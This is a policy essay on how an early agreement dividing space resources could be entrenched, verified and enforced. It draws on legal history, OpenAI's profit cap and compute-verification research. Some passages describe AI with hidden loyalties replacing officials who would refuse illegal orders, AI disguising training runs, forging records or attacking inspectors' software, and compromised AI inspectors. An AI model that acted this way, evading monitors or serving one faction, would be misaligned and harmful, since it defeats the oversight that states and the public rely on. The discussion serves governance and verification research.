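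Property rights can make a decision hard to reverse even when the people who made it were corrupt. In 1795 Georgia's legislature, many of whose members had taken bribes, sold about 35 million acres for less than two cents an acre. Angry voters replaced the legislators, and the next legislature cancelled the sale. But in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810) the US Supreme Court held that Georgia could not take the land back from people who had since bought it in good faith. Congress later paid more than $4 million to settle the claims.

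Something similar could happen with asteroids. Once pension funds owned shares in the mines, a government that regretted letting a few companies take so much would have to pay compensation or face years of litigation. The government would have two advantages over Georgia. It could tax the profits, since a tax isn't normally a seizure of property, and it could argue that investors had fair warning because the 2015 act had always made ownership subject to international obligations.

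Domestic mining law can also outlive the international plan it was supposed to fit into. In 1980 Congress passed an act to license seabed mining until the United States joined a treaty on the subject, which it never did. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up licences under the act, and within a week a mining company had applied for one instead of waiting for the international authority that other countries recognise. Supporters of an early agreement on space should probably expect the 2015 act to be used this way.

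Laws can also entrench sharing if enough people profit from it. In 1976 Alaskans amended their state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain mineral revenues into a fund whose principal the legislature can't spend. Since 1982 nearly every resident has received a yearly dividend, which gives voters a strong reason to guard the fund. But the dividend depends on ordinary law. In 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor vetoed about half the dividend money, which reduced each resident's payment to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the cut, but the principal remained protected by the constitution. A space fund on this model would need to entrench the payments as well as the savings.

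### When a statute overrides a treaty

American courts give treaties and federal statutes equal rank, so if the two conflict, the later one prevails inside the country. In *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888), sugar importers claimed that a treaty with the Dominican Republic exempted them from a duty. The Supreme Court held that they had to pay because Congress had imposed the duty by a later act, and that any complaint about the treaty was a matter for diplomats.

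Congress could also override a space agreement in domestic law by passing a later statute. Suppose the United States promised in 2027 to leave half of the asteroid belt to others, and in 2035 Congress opened all of it to American companies. The country would breach international law, but American judges would apply the 2035 statute. Passing that statute would take a majority in each house and the President's signature. In practice it would often also take the votes of 60 of the 100 senators, though a simple majority can change that Senate rule.

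US judges soften this effect because, since 1804, they have avoided reading a statute as a breach of international law if another reading is possible. To breach it, Congress would therefore have to be clear about what it was doing, which would be awkward for legislators who want to keep a promise vague.

A second obstacle is that some treaties have no direct force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court accepted that the United States had a duty to obey a judgment of the International Court of Justice, but held that Texas courts didn't have to follow it, even though President Bush had instructed them to. Laura Montgomery, a former government space lawyer, told Congress in 2017 that Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty also needs such a law. If she is right, American courts can't enforce Article VI against a company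 until Congress passes one.

Other countries protect treaties better than the United States does. The French constitution ranks them above statutes, and Dutch judges must set aside a statute that conflicts with a treaty provision binding on everyone. Most Japanese lawyers also rank treaties above statutes. But the United States has most of the rockets, and Congress can override an early agreement.

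### England after 1688

Douglass North and Barry Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) is the best-known argument that domestic checks make a ruler's promises credible. England's Stuart kings had forced wealthy subjects to lend them money and often repaid it late or not at all. In 1672 Charles II stopped most payments to his bankers. In 1688 James II fled, and Parliament gave the throne to William and Mary on condition that the Crown could no longer tax or suspend laws without Parliament's consent. A later act stopped the Crown from dismissing judges at will.

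North and Weingast argue that lenders now believed the government's promises, because a king who wanted to default would need the agreement of a Parliament full of people with property to lose. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on the government's long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in the 1730s.

To see what that fall might mean, suppose a lender could earn 3% safely and lost everything if the government defaulted. The lender would accept 14% if the chance of default each year, $p$, satisfied

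$$(1-p) \times 1.14 = 1.03$$

which gives a chance of almost 10% a year. On this reading, the new constitution removed nearly all of that risk, and the Crown became stronger by giving up the power to cheat. It could now borrow enough to fight France.

Critics doubt that the constitution deserves so much credit. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in 2006 that British interest rates stayed high and unstable for decades after 1688 and followed wars more closely than reforms. Gregory Clark found no sign in private returns on land that property had become safer. David Stasavage argues that Parliament protected lenders mainly when the Whigs, whom many lenders supported, were in control. His account is the most worrying for a space agreement because it suggests that a legislature will restrain a government only if people who gain from the promise have seats in it, and foreigners with a claim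 to part of the asteroid belt would have no seats.

The English checks also worked because the Crown was poor and needed Parliament's taxes every year. Parliament had recently executed one king and replaced another, and North and Weingast treat that threat of removal as essential. A government that owned self-replicating factories could fund itself without taxes, much as some oil states do, and might have little reason to fear removal.

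### If nobody has to carry out the order

Courts have no army. In the United States, the marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the Justice Department, which is under the President. Court judgments against the government and votes by the legislature both work because officials obey them.

In December 2024, South Korea's parliament could use its constitutional right to overrule the president only because soldiers didn't stop the vote. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December and sent troops to parliament. Some lawmakers climbed over the fence to get in, and 190 members voted unanimously to lift the decree. Commanders later testified that Yoon had ordered them to drag lawmakers out, which he denied. Many soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force. Yoon backed down within hours, and the Constitutional Court removed him the following April.

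Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this check by replacing the people who might refuse. They worry about AI that is loyal to one leader, openly or secretly, and about a few people having exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion and cyberattacks.

The argument concerns systems that don't yet exist. A coup would be harder if several institutions had comparable AI, and a court with its own AI investigators might catch an illegal order sooner than judges do now. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want governments to share access to advanced systems among several institutions, inspect those systems for hidden loyalties, and forbid AI that helps officials break the law. These safeguards are also domestic laws, and they would have to be in place before anyone had the means to ignore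 them.

If a space agreement rests on an ordinary statute, a dominant government may be able to escape it without a coup by persuading legislators to repeal the statute, perhaps by offering their voters a share of the gains. If the agreement is entrenched in the constitution, so that an ordinary vote can't repeal it, the government would have to break the law openly, and its success would then depend more on whether people obeyed its orders. A constitutional limit on space claims would therefore be more useful in a country that had also kept its army from becoming loyal to one person.

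At first, companies are easier to hold to the law than governments are. A court can freeze a company's bank accounts, a regulator can cancel its launch licence, and the police can arrest its directors. Those powers shrink if the government comes to depend on the company for defence or administration, and they could vanish if the company had an automated army.

### A pledge to share extreme profits

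Some researchers would rather companies commit themselves before becoming that powerful. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2020) proposed the Windfall Clause, a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. They measure profits against world economic output, so ordinary success wouldn't trigger the clause.

In one illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output. It owes 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. A company that earned 2% of it, or $2.4 trillion, would owe

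$$0.01 \times 1{,}080 + 0.2 \times 1{,}200 \approx 251 \text{ billion dollars}$$

which is about a tenth of its profits. A company that earned ten times as much would owe about a third.

The pledge is cheap to sign because most companies will never earn a windfall large enough to have to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American company law generally lets directors sign one, since it could earn the company goodwill with the public, governments and its own staff. They propose making the pledge a contract so that a court could enforce it. But a company that saw a windfall coming could move its best business to an affiliate that hadn't signed, or ask the other party to renegotiate while offering any terms still looked generous. No leading AI company is publicly known to have signed such a pledge.

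### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI made a similar promise in 2019, and it lasted about six years. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose stated purpose was to make sure that advanced AI benefits everyone. In March 2019 it set up a company, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise money. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. Everything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

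The terms started to loosen before anyone came near the cap. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling in under four years. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Sceptics about AI coups count on employees to refuse orders, but these employees helped overturn a decision by the board that was supposed to guard the mission.

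Investors then pressed for ordinary shares, and in 2024 and 2025 some made part of their funding depend on a restructuring. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Under this plan the nonprofit would have lost control. Former employees, Nobel laureates and others objected in an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*. After talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities there, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, though the company would still remove the cap.

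The change took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake worth roughly $130 billion at the time. It also got the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. The attorneys general did not insist on the cap. Their conditions concerned control:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
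- On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.
- A safety committee of the foundation can stop the release of a model.
- The company must give the attorneys general notice of major changes to its governance.

OpenAI describes the new structure as simpler and says the foundation has become one of the best-funded charities in history. Altman has said the cap made sense when one project seemed likely to dominate AI but not when many companies compete. Critics say the public had a claim to almost everything above the cap and gave it up for a quarter of the shares. They also doubt that the foundation will overrule the company, because nearly the same people sit on both boards.

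Which side has the stronger case depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose, to simplify, that the investors' caps had totaled $1 trillion and the nonprofit had received only what was left.

| Total value to divide | Nonprofit's part with the cap | Nonprofit's part at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
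| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion |

The extra shares would narrow the gap in the lower rows, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed by how much. The new deal leaves the nonprofit richer in most ordinary futures but poorer in the extreme ones, which the cap was designed for.

Nobody had to break the law to remove the cap. The nonprofit's board agreed to the change, and two elected officials chose not to oppose it. OpenAI didn't yet have a decisive lead. It still needed money, and potential investors wanted the cap removed. An early agreement on space could face the same pressure years before anyone has a decisive lead, if investors in the leading launch company decide that the agreement's limits are reducing the company's value.

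The promise of control held up better because someone outside the company could defend it. Charity law gives an attorney general the right to sue over a nonprofit's assets, so OpenAI had to negotiate. No American official has a comparable duty to protect other countries' share of space, and those countries would struggle to get an American court to hear them. A domestic law that let those countries or an independent trustee sue would at least make a promise about space harder to trade away quietly.

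## Could AI make breaches of a space agreement visible in time?

AI could probably help inspectors notice a large breach of a space agreement within months, but a small breach that grew quickly might stay hidden until nobody could stop it. If nobody knows about an illegal mine, a trustee can't sue over it and other states can't retaliate.

### Watching space

An inspector would have to track rocket launches, the mass they lift, mining, large-scale power collection, and any probes that leave the Solar System. They would also have to look for hidden AI systems and factories on Earth, where a state could prepare a breach before launching anything.

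Launches are hard to hide because satellites that watch for nuclear missiles can also spot the heat of a large rocket soon after liftoff. The type of rocket roughly indicates how much it can carry. The cargo is much harder to identify, since observers can't see whether a closed rocket holds mining robots or scientific instruments.

Radars and telescopes then follow what reaches Earth orbit. The European Space Agency (ESA 2026) reported in November that surveillance networks were regularly tracking about 47,360 objects, compared with about 40,000 in its report the year before (ESA 2025). It estimates that 68,450 objects are larger than 10 cm, so at least 21,000 go untracked. Most of them are debris, and a spacecraft that could mine or manufacture on a useful scale would be far bigger.

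Tracking an object doesn't always reveal who made it. ESA's annual space environment report (2026) notes that better sensors have revealed a lot of small debris, but nobody knows which events produced some of it. Attribution gets harder farther from Earth. In early 2022 Bill Gray, who writes software for tracking asteroids, predicted that a discarded SpaceX rocket stage would hit the Moon. He later concluded that the stage was Chinese, which China denied. If experts can confuse the rockets of two rival powers as near as the Moon, they might struggle to prove who was digging on an asteroid.

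Few governments could check such claims for themselves. *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space*, from the Geneva security policy centre GCSP, points out that only a handful of countries have advanced space surveillance. But those countries don't need anyone's permission to look. *Constant Vigilance* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, notes that monitoring doesn't necessarily require a binding agreement, and that combining several methods gives more confidence than using one.

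AI may help most with sorting the objects in orbit. There were about 15,000 satellites at the start of 2026, and Brookings' *AI drives new opportunities and risks in space* (2026) cites a projection of 100,000 by 2030, far too many for people to examine one by one. Wang's *Space AI* (2025) reports that large constellations such as SpaceX's Starlink already rely on automated checks for possible collisions. Researchers have also trained neural networks to tell satellites from rocket bodies and debris by how each object's brightness changes as it turns.

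Software can also search old telescope images. In 2024 the Asteroid Institute, a research group, reported using it to find about 27,500 candidate asteroids in archived images. A similar search might show when an unexplained object first appeared, which would help establish who launched it. Telling a permitted mine from a forbidden one would be much harder.

### Small beginnings

If factories in space could build more factories, counting launches would reveal much less. Suppose one flight delivers a 100-tonne factory to an asteroid, and the factory doubles in size every six months using local material. After ten years it would weigh

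$$100 \times 2^{20} \approx 105 \text{ million tonnes}$$

which is about 6,000 times the mass of everything people now have in Earth orbit.

An industry much larger than that would be impossible to miss. A power plant that captured a thousandth of the Sun's output at the Earth's distance would need collectors with about 550,000 times the Earth's surface area. It would also glow in infrared light, because nearly all the energy it used would end up as heat.

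The first factory would be much easier to miss. An asteroid 10 km across in the main belt absorbs about 14 gigawatts of sunlight and gives it off as heat. A nuclear-powered factory using 1 gigawatt would raise that heat output by only 7%. Asteroids vary in brightness as they spin, so astronomers might not notice the change unless they were watching that asteroid closely.

Probes to other stars are a special case because a single launch could complete the breach. At 1% of the speed of light, a probe would travel almost as far in three months as Voyager 1 has in 49 years. Inspectors would have to find the launch equipment before it was used.

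### Visits to the Moon and beyond

The Outer Space Treaty helps inspectors a little. Under Article XI, states agree to report the nature, location and results of their activities, but only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", according to the text in Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*. Article XII lets them visit other states' bases if they give reasonable advance notice.

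Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty doesn't cover stations in orbit. Because it makes visits to bases reciprocal, a host might also refuse a country that had no base of its own to open in return. The Antarctic Treaty is stronger because it gives inspectors complete freedom of access at any time, and its parties have inspected one another's stations since the 1960s. An early agreement on space could copy that rule on access.

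Distance would still be a problem. NASA's Psyche spacecraft left Earth in October 2023 and is due to reach its target in the asteroid belt in 2029. At that speed, inspectors sent from Earth could hardly detect a breach there in time, so they or their instruments would have to be on site before work began.

### Checking what AI systems are doing

A space agreement might also need checks on AI, because hidden AI systems could design and run the factories used to breach it. If-then rules triggered by AI progress would need such checks even to determine when they had taken effect.

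*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors must confirm that a country's declared computers did what the country said they did, and that it has no undeclared ones. It describes six largely independent ways to check. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the connections between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying. The methods that rely on people could start fairly soon, but the technical ones still need substantial research.

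Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could also start counting chips in data centres right away. The inspectors would visit the sites and install cameras to make sure no chips were removed. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips from the factory is more promising than hunting for secret data centres, partly because few factories can make the chips.

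Inspectors could then compare the computing the chips did with the most they could have done. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. Inspectors might account for 6.8 million of them, for example by re-running samples of the declared work on a computer that both sides trust. The remaining 400,000 would be too few for a forbidden training run that needs 1 million. But three such data centres could pool their unexplained hours to complete the run, and training across several sites is getting easier.

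Power meters might show what kind of work the chips are doing. When thousands of chips train a model, they compute together and pause roughly once a second to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed software that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, it detected nearly nine in ten of the best-disguised training runs within a day. Those runs needed roughly two to four times as much computing as undisguised ones.

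*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested its method on measurements from a real Nvidia chip, including training hidden within other declared work. The false-alarm rate was 0.1%, so a thousand honest data centres would produce about one false alarm a day. The method hasn't yet been tested on a real data centre, and other work with a rhythm similar to training can set it off.

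| Method | Status in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and inspecting data centres | Possible now | Misses chips that nobody declared |
| Measuring a site's total power or heat | Possible now | Doesn't show what the computers are doing |
| Recognising training from a site's power use | Works in simulation | Other rhythmic work can look similar |
| Recording all traffic in and out of a cluster | Proposed design | Both sides must trust the recorder |
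| Tamper-resistant meters inside chips | Needs years of research | Takes years to spread to enough chips |
| Cryptographic proofs about a computation | Work, mostly on smaller models | Costly at the largest scale |

The proposal to record traffic comes from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026). Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most were the least mature. Meters inside chips, for example, could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If the AI transition comes within a few years, they may arrive too late.

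### Proofs that keep the contents secret

Zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove a fact about a computation without revealing its contents. To make one, a company first publishes a short digital fingerprint of its AI model, which commits the company to that exact model. It then runs the model and expresses each step as equations. The checker sends random challenges, and a company whose equations were false would almost certainly fail one of them.

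This saves the checker a lot of work. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a common technique that checks a sum of $2^n$ numbers in $n$ rounds, so a sum of about a billion numbers takes 30 rounds.

Making the proof is the slow part. One system takes almost 15 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model, fairly small by current standards, processed one passage of text correctly. Proving one step of further training takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proof times may be falling quickly, since Xia and colleagues also list a company's system that can prove a 31-billion-parameter model's output at 53 tokens, or word fragments, per second. *Beyond Training* (2026) still judged such proofs too expensive for the most advanced models, and none of the four vendors it examined offered them.

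*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of the computation by testing the finished model instead of proving how the company trained it. The company commits to a model, an auditor chooses the test questions, and the company proves its model's score. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the main parts of the calculation took 131 seconds. But a model that passes might still behave differently in use, and it is harder to check that a deployed AI system will obey a treaty.

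A space mining company could use a similar proof to show that its total output was below a quota without revealing where its mines were. The proof would cover only the records the company supplied, so it would not show that the company's scales were accurate or that it had no other mines.

### When inspection is dangerous

A state with nothing to hide may still have good reason to refuse inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the other side would rather attack or build more weapons, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

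In a simplified version of their model, a state that cheats succeeds with probability $\lambda$ in each period. If it fails, its rival catches it with probability $\tau$ and ends the deal. Suppose that success is worth $g$ times as much to the state as keeping the deal, both measured against what it would get after the deal collapsed. If cheating costs nothing, the state will keep the deal when

$$\tau \geq \frac{\lambda(g-1)}{1-\lambda}$$

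With $g = 5$ and a 10% chance of success per period, the rival needs a 44% chance of catching a failed attempt. If the chance of success rises to 15%, it needs a 71% chance. If AI makes breaches quicker and more valuable, it could force states to accept much more intrusive inspections.

Although Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, it obstructed inspections of presidential palaces and security offices. The United States took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself, since the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams.

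Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships but not aircraft. Spies could easily see a battleship under construction, so nobody needed inspectors. Aircraft were harder to limit because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers, and thorough inspections would have exposed how weak Britain's defences were. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) discusses the general problem states face in limiting a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones.

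Large structures in space are like battleships, because other states can watch them through telescopes without going inside. Data centres are more like aircraft factories, because the same chips might be used to run a mining company and plan a war on the same day. An inspector who could see everything might also steal the AI model. A space agreement would therefore be easier to monitor if it limited visible things, such as collectors and mines, and relied as little as possible on checking AI.

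### Could AI inspectors keep secrets?

An AI inspector that reported only violations might make inspection safer. The United States and the Soviet Union used a much simpler version of this idea in their 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. At one Soviet factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing technical details of permitted ones.

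An AI inspector could do this for far more complicated questions. It could read a company's code and records inside a sealed computer, send out a verdict, and then let both sides erase everything else, whereas human inspectors can't forget what they saw. If the system sent one yes-or-no answer a day about each of 1,000 sites, it would release at most 1,000 bits a day, about as much information as a sentence or two. Even a corrupt inspector would struggle to smuggle out an AI model through those answers.

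Both sides would still have to trust an AI inspector. Coe and Vaynman warn that a state may suspect a third-party inspector of taking sides, or fear that a rival has infiltrated it. An AI inspector could also have hidden loyalties. Scher and Thiergart think a mutually trusted AI would be very useful, but that having one depends on favourable developments in the technology.

A verdict without evidence may not persuade anyone either. If the inspector reported a violation and the accused state denied it, other governments would want evidence, which might contain the secrets the arrangement was meant to protect. A violation report could trigger a second inspection by a system the accused state had helped to build, but that would take time rivals might not have.

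### How late is too late?

Suppose a cheat's industry doubles every six months while its rival holds still. If the rival discovers the breach after $t$ months, the cheat has grown by a factor of

$$2^{t/6}$$

With a three-month detection lag, that is about 1.4, so the two sides are still fairly close. With an eighteen-month lag, it is 8. Faster growth makes delay much worse:

| Cheat's doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 18 months |
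|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 months | 2 | 16 | 64 |
| 1 month | 8 | 4,096 | 262,144 |

Verification helps only if it detects a breach before breakout, the point at which the cheat is too strong for others to reverse what it has done. If breakout comes when the cheat reaches ten times its starting size, a cheat that doubles every six months gets there in about 20 months. Rivals that detect the breach after three months then have 17 months to agree on what they have seen and respond, but only two months if detection takes eighteen. If the cheat doubles every month, even detection after three months leaves them only about ten days.

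Battleships took years to build, so governments between the world wars could learn of a breach slowly and still have time to respond. In space, inspectors might gain time by watching for preparations, such as tests of self-copying factories.

An agreement could also make delay less dangerous by letting honest parties grow. If the rival's permitted industry doubled every year, the cheat's industry would be only 2.8 times as large after eighteen months, instead of 8 times. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a state allowed a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one allowed none, because a few extra weapons would change the balance less. For the same reason, a ban on all space industry would need faster inspection than a cap on its size.

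### AI could help the cheat too

The main objection is that AI might improve concealment more than inspection. Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways to disguise training, and a capable AI system might find a more efficient ninth. It could also forge years of consistent records or attack the inspectors' software. Better algorithms would reduce the number of chips a secret project needed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that already bans groups of more than 16 advanced chips outside monitored sites, and acknowledges that progress in AI could weaken the treaty.

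States might stop trusting the monitors even if nobody had fooled them. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that mutual verification could be undermined if states think subversion is likely enough. As a last resort, states could switch off their chips and let rivals confirm it, but would lose the chips' economic benefits.

Automation would weaken some current methods. Whistleblowing and interviews require staff who know what is going on, and a data centre run entirely by AI systems might have none. Chip tracking depends on a few factories on Earth, so it would fail once someone could make advanced chips in space.

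Concealment has physical limits, because any factory that uses energy gives off heat, however intelligent the AI running it. A violator would also have to keep its story consistent across power meters, telescopes and shipping records that different governments control. These obstacles make a very large industry hard to hide, but a violator would need to hide only until breakout. An agreement could require states to declare every self-replicating factory, whatever its size. Any undeclared factory would then be a breach, and inspectors wouldn't have to judge when a legal one had grown too large.

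The leading actor would probably have the best AI for hiding breaches, while its rivals would have to search for them with weaker systems. This is a good reason to install sensors and agree on inspection rules while the parties are still roughly equal. An actor that felt sure it had already won might not hide its breaches. It could expel the inspectors, and everyone would know at once but might no longer be able to do anything about it.

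## If a breach were seen, what could stop or punish it?

Other states could stop or punish a breach as long as they could still hurt the violator badly. If the violator gained a decisive strategic advantage, they would have to rely on restraints they had built earlier that it couldn't remove. Forethought suggests five ways for the United States and China to enforce a deal over future resources. The two countries could grow in fixed proportion to each other, renegotiate in stages, commit AI systems to punish breaches, build a joint enforcer, or merge some of their functions. Forethought is unsure whether these would be enough, but is more hopeful than not.

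### Growing in step

If two countries grow in fixed proportion, neither should become able to overpower the other. Suppose the United States and China begin with equal industries in space and agree to stay equal. If one takes an extra asteroid, the other can take one too, and both can then return to the deal. Forethought thinks this could work if each side can see how strong the other is, both care enough about future cooperation, and no single breach gives either side a decisive advantage.

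Growth makes such a deal easier to keep, because each side can expect more from later years than it could seize today. In the repeated game, a 45% yearly chance that the two states' dealings would end cut the effective discount factor to 0.495, just below the 0.5 that the deal required. If every payoff also grew by 10% a year, the factor would be

$$0.495 \times 1.1 \approx 0.54$$

and the deal would hold. The effect would fade once the two countries were using most of the Solar System and had little left to divide.

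Equal growth is expensive for the side that could grow faster. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. If they started level, after ten years the American economy would be larger by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{2.5}{2}\right)^{10} \approx 9.3$$

To stay level with China, the United States would have to give up about 89% of what it could otherwise have had by then. Its companies and voters might not put up with that for long.

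Forethought worries most that one side could secretly acquire the technology to break away. Keeping the sides' factories and power plants in proportion wouldn't prevent this, since a decisive weapon might not take much industry to build.

### Renegotiating every few decades

Forethought's second idea is for the two countries to divide only the resources they expect to use within about 20 years and promise to negotiate over the rest near the end of that period. Neither country would then have to guess now how much distant galaxies will be worth to it.

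The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is a partial precedent. Its twelve original parties set aside their territorial disputes, and any country with a vote under the treaty could call a conference to review it once it had been in force for thirty years. Forethought thinks the review clause may have made the treaty possible, because the parties didn't know how valuable Antarctic resources would turn out to be.

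When the Antarctic Treaty's first thirty years ended in 1991, no party called a review conference. That October the parties signed a protocol that bans mining in Antarctica, and any voting party can ask for a review of the protocol from 2048. The treaty itself stays in force unless its parties agree to change it, which protects the weaker ones. But nobody had found Antarctic minerals worth the cost of mining, so no strong country had much reason to demand better terms.

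Power shifted between the two stages of Intelsat, an international organisation that ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Under its interim agreements of 1964, an American company, Comsat, held 61% of the shares and votes and managed the system. European governments accepted this partly because the terms were temporary and they expected to bargain from a better position later. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, tied each member's share to its use of the network and capped any member's vote at 40%. An international staff later took over management from Comsat.

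The strongest member of Intelsat therefore gave up some control, but it did so after the other members had become more important to the network, so the new terms followed the change in power. After an AI transition, power could instead shift toward the strongest party. Forethought itself raises the objection that if one party has become much stronger by the time of the review, the new terms will reflect that, and the weaker party will lose most of the insurance it wanted from the deal.

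Intelsat's members also had a simple means of enforcement, because the United States had the only Western rockets that could launch such satellites. In 1974 it launched Symphonie, a French and German communications satellite, after the two countries accepted the condition that they not use it to compete commercially with Intelsat. Europeans resented this condition, and it helped persuade them to build their own rocket, Ariane. A country that controls most launches could enforce a space agreement against others in the same way for a while, but it could not use that power against itself.

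Forethought warns that if a deal has a known end date, both sides might race to be stronger at the next negotiation, so the deal could collapse early. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, adds that AI developers who expected a limit to lapse could spend the final years preparing to expand, and that anyone who wanted to influence the renewal would know when to organise. Finke still recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing the limits.

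A space agreement could also keep its terms in force until both sides agreed to new ones. The stronger side would then have to leave or break the agreement to get more, instead of waiting for it to expire. This would help only if the stronger side still lost something by leaving or breaking it.

### Staying vulnerable on purpose

Each side can punish the other only if the other remains vulnerable, which is what the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was meant to ensure.

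Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply deterrence to AI in what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could begin with cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. A state that expects this has little reason to try. This would help a space agreement because rivals would act against an AI project that could make a breach unstoppable, before anyone had taken the asteroid belt.

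According to Longterm Wiki, critics at several research institutes doubt that rivals could see a dangerous project in time, agree on what counts as one, or attack it without starting a larger war. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on the first two points. The forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that both sides know radar can detect a missile attack. Evidence of a dangerous advance in AI would be more like the opinion of a panel of experts who often disagree. A government might hesitate too long or attack a harmless project.

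A state could also protect its most important computers by moving them. Data centres in deep bunkers would be harder to bomb, and factories in the asteroid belt could eventually build computers there, too far away for a missile from Earth to reach quickly.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

A more formal version appears in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. The group recommends this scenario, which it calls Plan A, rather than predicting it. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, make AI research public and let companies in many countries catch up. They also agree to make their new computing power easy for each other to destroy.

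Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a deal under which the United States and China would each build their new data centres outside their own territory. Nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, and their chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China. If China found that the United States had broken the deal, it would stop the messages and destroy the data centres. China's data centres would be in Canada, where the United States could do the same, so neither country would have to bomb the other's homeland.

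A violator gains nothing by jamming the messages, because its chips stop working when the messages stop arriving. This is an advantage over a device that must act in order to punish. To keep its chips running, the violator would have to remove the lock or make chips without one. The same method could, in principle, work for mining robots, provided that every robot they built also had the lock.

The destruction is meant to undo whatever the parties gained from the pause. Kokotajlo says in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that the world might build ten or even a hundred times as much computing power while the deal lasted. If the deal then collapsed, everyone could race to superintelligence much faster than before. Forethought warns that the extra chips could cause a fast intelligence explosion that a shortage of computing power would otherwise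 have prevented.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks deliberate vulnerability could make a crisis worse. A country that feared losing its data centres might seize its rival's first, or strike because of a false alarm. Canada and Mongolia might also refuse to be hosts, or demand a lot in return.

The forum post argues that if China's economy depended less on advanced chips than America's, China might gain by destroying both countries' data centres even though nobody had broken the deal. The post also objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before the threats start. In the scenario, the two presidents shout at each other over the phone and eventually compromise. One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better idea, and thought that even this loose arrangement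 would greatly improve on the present.

The lack of a procedure would matter at least as much in space, where most disputes would probably be about small or ambiguous acts. A threat to destroy a large part of the world economy is not believable when the violation is a mine exceeding its quota by 5%. The parties would need smaller penalties, such as slowing some of the violator's chips for a month, and a tribunal that could decide quickly when to use them.

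### How long do its authors expect the deal to last?

Friedman reports that the authors' own analysis gives the agreement roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be

$$1 - 0.52^{1/10} \approx 6.3\%$$

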